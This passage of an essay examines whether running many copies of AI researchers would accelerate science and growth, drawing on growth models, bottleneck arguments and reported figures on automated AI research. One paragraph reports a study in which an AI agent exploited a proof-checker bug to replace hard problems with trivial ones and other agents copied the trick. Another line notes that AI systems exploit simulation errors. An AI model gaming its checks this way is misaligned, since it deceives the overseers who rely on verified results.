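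Mathematics suits current systems well, because a computer can check every step of a proof and nobody has to build anything. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify it. With such a checker, a company can run thousands of copies on one problem and keep only the attempt that works. This is harder when a wrong answer takes months to detect.

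AI systems already do a good deal of routine research inside AI companies. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the company's estimates. In October, agents finished without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the work of writing the code that runs finished models.

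METR also examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so outsiders cannot easily judge these numbers.

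If further training corrects a weakness in the original, every copy that starts from the new file has the improvement, and anyone with access to the new model can benefit as soon as it comes out. People have to pass on a new skill one student at a time, and the next generation has to learn it again. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives an idea of how large such an improvement can be. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, though the experiment tested only one task.

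### Learning in a particular laboratory

Like the British puddlers, a new research chemist has to learn some things on the job, such as which instrument drifts on warm days and which supplier's reagent contains an impurity. An AI model that has learned mostly from text and computer tasks will lack this knowledge, and so will every copy of it.

Copies can, however, learn such things together. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways. A company can store what each copy saw and did, and train the model further on these records. Or each copy can compute how its own experience should change the model's parameters, and the company can average these changes and apply the average to every copy. If a thousand copies each work for a week, the updated model can draw on about 19 years of experience, whereas Liebig's students could share only what they had time to explain.

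This works less well than the arithmetic suggests when the lesson depends on judgment. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A record might show that an experienced chemist stopped a reaction early but leave out the faint colour change that made her stop it. A copy that runs reactions itself, through a robot or a human assistant, can find out what happens if it lets the reaction continue.

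Companies may also restrict sharing, as the German dye firms did with their chemists. A drug company would presumably object if a model learned from its failed experiments and was then used by a competitor. In that case, copies would have to learn each company's laboratory habits separately, though only once per company.

Laboratory experience also takes time to acquire, because copying a researcher does not make reactions run or patients respond any faster. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect ideas to become almost free while the cost of physical tests stays high. An AI system can propose a new drug in minutes, but clinical testing can take a decade. They therefore expect AI to advance fastest in fields where a computer can check the results.

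### Shared blind spots

Variety helped Germany's dye industry. But a thousand copies of one model may add much less variety than a thousand different people, because the copies learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Reviewers who are copies of one researcher can share a blind spot, which limits how many errors they catch together. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw in a proof 20 percent of the time. If five reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewers are copies, and half of their misses come from a blind spot they all share, they will all miss the flaw at least 10 percent of the time, however many copies there are.

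Genewein and colleagues think human groups outperform individuals mainly because they can divide up the work and their members know different things. Copies can clearly divide up work, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether copies that differ only in their instructions can also complement one another. Tomašev and colleagues list "cognitive monoculture" among the present limitations of AI scientists.

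Generating many ideas does not guarantee variety. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared them with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to people's but fell far behind them in concrete approaches. Because the comparison measures resemblance to human work, an excellent idea that no person published would count against a model. Still, a company probably could not cover every promising approach just by generating more proposals.

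A company can make copies more different by training some further on chemistry and others on statistics, or by giving them different evidence. It can also have models from other companies check their work. The copies Karnofsky describes also diverge as they gain different experience, and he expects people to copy whichever turns out best. Human researchers share blind spots too, particularly if they trained in the same research school, so copies should not have to be perfectly independent.

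Sharing lessons makes the problem harder, because copies become more alike the more often they pool what they have learned, and a bad lesson can spread as easily as a good one. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but the researchers who ran the study think that giving them such power could have contained it.

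## Would copying researchers make the economy grow faster?

In the idea production function, technology grows by about 1.25 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same equation to a much faster-growing number of AI researchers. Their calculation starts when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer train larger models because there isn't enough electricity. Research effort still grows fivefold every year for a decade, because each year better algorithms let companies run 2.5 times as many copies of the AI systems on the same chips, and the computing power for running them doubles.

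After ten years, research effort is about ten million times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology is then about 50 times as advanced, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the old rate. Solving the equation with their values and a starting growth rate of 1.25 percent gives closer to 33 times, or 280 years. Changing the assumptions affects the result much more than this difference does.

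| Change to the assumptions | Technology after ten years | Years of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 times | 280 |
| λ and β are both half as large | 7.6 times | 160 |
| Fivefold growth stops after five years | 6 times | 140 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead | 2.8 times | 80 |
| Each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to growth | 1.6 times | 40 |

Halving both exponents leaves their ratio unchanged, so the equation fits the past equally well, but the result falls by three-quarters. The last row matters most. In the standard equation, every doubling of research effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.68. In the last row, each doubling adds only about 0.65 percentage points, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. This could happen if researchers first divide up the work that can be done in parallel, and most newcomers after that have to wait for other people's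 results.

The economist Philip Trammell suggested this version to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who admit that it makes their case less clear. American research effort has risen about twentyfold since 1930, which is a little over four doublings, while their forecast requires 23. The historical figures are too smooth for us to tell which rule held even for the first four doublings.

### A loop that doctoral training lacked

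Better technology did little to speed up the training of people. A richer Germany could pay for more professors, but they still had to grow up and go through university. Better technology can increase the number of AI researchers much more directly. If copies of an AI researcher find an algorithm that halves the computing power each copy needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips and have them look for the next improvement.

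Such a loop can also fade quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, introduced in 1959. It saved researchers some time, including those at Xerox designing the next copier, but far too little to keep the loop going.

The strength of the loop depends on the ratio λ/β. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles once and afterwards rises in proportion to technology. With the economy-wide ratio of 0.31, the doubling eventually makes technology 24 percent better. That adds 24 percent more researchers, who improve technology by another 7 percent, and the next round adds 2 percent. The number of researchers levels off at 2.7 times its original size. With a ratio of 1, every round would bring another doubling. Above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and growth would keep accelerating.

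For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues' estimated exponents give a ratio of about 5. Estimates for several kinds of software are also usually above 1, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, though they see only a roughly even chance that automated software research would accelerate by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also gives 50 percent for software, along with 65 percent for a loop through better chip technology and 80 percent for one through making more chips, all based on judgment rather than measurement. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in theory, such growth would become infinite at a definite date. They expect physical limits to slow it long before then, but nobody knows when.

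AI companies have given mixed reports of how strong the loop is so far. In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

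Both statements can be true. If ideas in AI are becoming harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, and its head has commercial reasons to describe its methods as powerful. Companies may also differ, since METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

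### Weak links

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to "weak links", tasks that limit overall output when everything else improves. For example, a computer can invert a huge matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

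Suppose a research project takes ten months, five of thinking and five of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months, and the laboratory finishes 1.8 times as many projects a year. If the thinking takes no time, the laboratory finishes twice as many, and more thinking can raise that number only by making the experiments shorter.

Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of costs, then:

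new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the ten-month project, s and σ are both 0.5, which gives the same doubling. Other values give the following results.

| Share of costs in the perfected tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software in the American economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all pay for work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
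| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, perfect software would raise output by about 1 percent, and perfecting half of all paid work would raise it by less than a fifth. But these results depend heavily on σ, and large gains come only when few weak links remain.

The same reasoning applies to research itself. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If thinking makes up 70 percent of the cost of research, laboratory work makes up the rest, and σ is 0.5, then unlimited thinking multiplies effective research effort by 3.3 rather than by ten million. In the growth equation, this eventually makes technology about 46 percent more advanced than it would have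 been, which puts it about 30 years ahead.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. Growth would eventually approach 19 percent, but only after a very long time. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

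These figures come from a preliminary version from March 2026 and may change. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) put growth in 2040 at 13 percent in the faster scenario. The historical estimates behind the simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. From this they infer that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

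### How quickly could the weak links go?

The formula for perfected tasks leaves out the possibility of spending the savings on the weak links. In the research example, if thinking became free, it would release 70 percent of the budget. If the laboratory spent all of that on experiments, it could run 3.3 times as many, and effective research effort would rise elevenfold instead of 3.3 times. Technology would eventually be about twice as advanced. This assumes that equipment and technicians cost the same as before, but a rush to build laboratories could make both more expensive, much as the American defence build-up of the early 1980s raised researchers' pay.

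*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of response in a model with several research sectors. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips make software research cheaper. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, even if no single sector could sustain the acceleration alone.

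In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, so much of the disagreement is about speed. They take the pace of automation from past decades, when machines replaced typists and welders one industry at a time. If AI can learn new tasks much faster than engineers could build machines for them, that pace is a poor guide. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute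 largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Evidence about how fast AI is taking over laboratory and factory work would be more useful than better scores on tasks that AI already does well, which cannot settle the dispute.

Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that automating factories may matter more than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research, because the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

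### What more thinking can speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the bottleneck argument by saying that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance very quickly while particle physics stood still. Rapid progress in some fields helps less if the slow fields are ones people care about most, such as medicine, or if the fast fields soon need results from the slow ones.

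They also expect AI to make much better use of each experiment. Thinking would be so abundant that it could be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the data. AI could also reuse old data, or replace some experiments with simulations. Tomašev and colleagues see limits to both. Old data show which things occurred together but often not which caused which. Simulations are frequently crude, and AI systems are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's errors. A laboratory can use simulations to discard weak ideas, but it still has to test the promising ones. For example, AI has predicted millions of new crystal structures, but researchers have to make a material before they can measure how it behaves.

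Thinking can make some equipment much cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, partly because people invented better methods. Research that needs a particle accelerator is harder to speed up, because accelerators take years to build and many groups compete to use them. Some materials, such as the rare earth elements in strong magnets, come from only a few places.

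AI research also depends on equipment, in the form of computing power. Better choices of experiment, like those of the best model in TasteVal, get more research out of existing chips. Thinking can also improve the design of the next chip, but making it requires building a factory and supplying it with electricity.

Clinical trials are probably the clearest case of a step that thinking cannot replace. Developing an approved drug costs $2.6 billion by one estimate, and the cost after inflation has roughly doubled every nine years despite computer-aided design and faster laboratory screening. Trials need suitable volunteers, who are harder to find when a treatment is tailored to a small group of patients.

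AI could still raise the number of new drugs by choosing better candidates. If better design raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to five in ten, the same hospitals and volunteers would produce five times as many approved drugs, although each would take as long as before. Regulators can also shorten some delays. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

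Finally, firms have to adopt what researchers invent. Copies could help where the obstacle is a shortage of engineers, as it was for steelmakers in Birmingham, Alabama. Copies would have done little for Soviet factories, because their managers did not want new technology.

Competition can also influence what firms try to invent. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI at first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields. As AI takes over more research tasks, rivals overtake each new product sooner, and under some conditions firms go back to small, safe improvements. Progress may continue through a larger number of these improvements, but it slows if they shrink too fast.

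Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by about 5 percent. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because more productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt it. AI can also widen research. After the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

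### Who will learn to check the work?

If AI can't yet choose research problems or judge results reliably, people with expertise have to do it. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on drug development in which AI helped most at firms with deep knowledge of their field, because those firms could recognise the AI's false leads. Better AI may therefore make experts more valuable, at least for a time.

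The same AI can make beginners less valuable. Liebig's students learned chemistry by doing analyses that he needed for his research. OpenAI's "research intern" carries out the sort of well-defined tasks that a new doctoral student often does. If a professor can get an analysis from an AI system in an hour, he has less reason to spend a grant on a student who needs three weeks and a lot of help. A company has even less reason to train a beginner, who may leave for a competitor.

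Each of these decisions can be sensible by itself and still leave too few experts later. The damage would also appear slowly. If a country has 10,000 researchers, 250 of whom retire every year, and cuts its yearly intake from 250 to 125, it still has 8,750 after ten years, most of them experienced. Once the shortage is obvious, training replacements takes another decade.

Figures on new doctorates can't yet show whether this is happening, because most people who graduate in 2026 began around 2020 or 2021, before AI systems could do much research. Admissions should respond sooner, and in China in 2025 they were still far above their level a decade earlier. But admissions also depend on government budgets and the job market, so even a sharp fall would not show that AI was the cause.

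A shortage of experts could limit growth even with billions of copies. If AI helped each expert check ten times as many results, research could expand tenfold without more experts, but after that it could grow only as fast as the number of experts or their speed. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if a few tasks always need people, growth likewise rises for decades and eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work.

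This limit disappears where a computer can do the checking, as with formal proofs. AI might also shorten training, since a student with a patient tutor available at any hour may learn faster than one who sees a busy professor once a week. But a student who lets AI do the exercises may learn less. Universities could keep some routine research for students even when a copy would do it faster, but they would then have to pay for the training itself.
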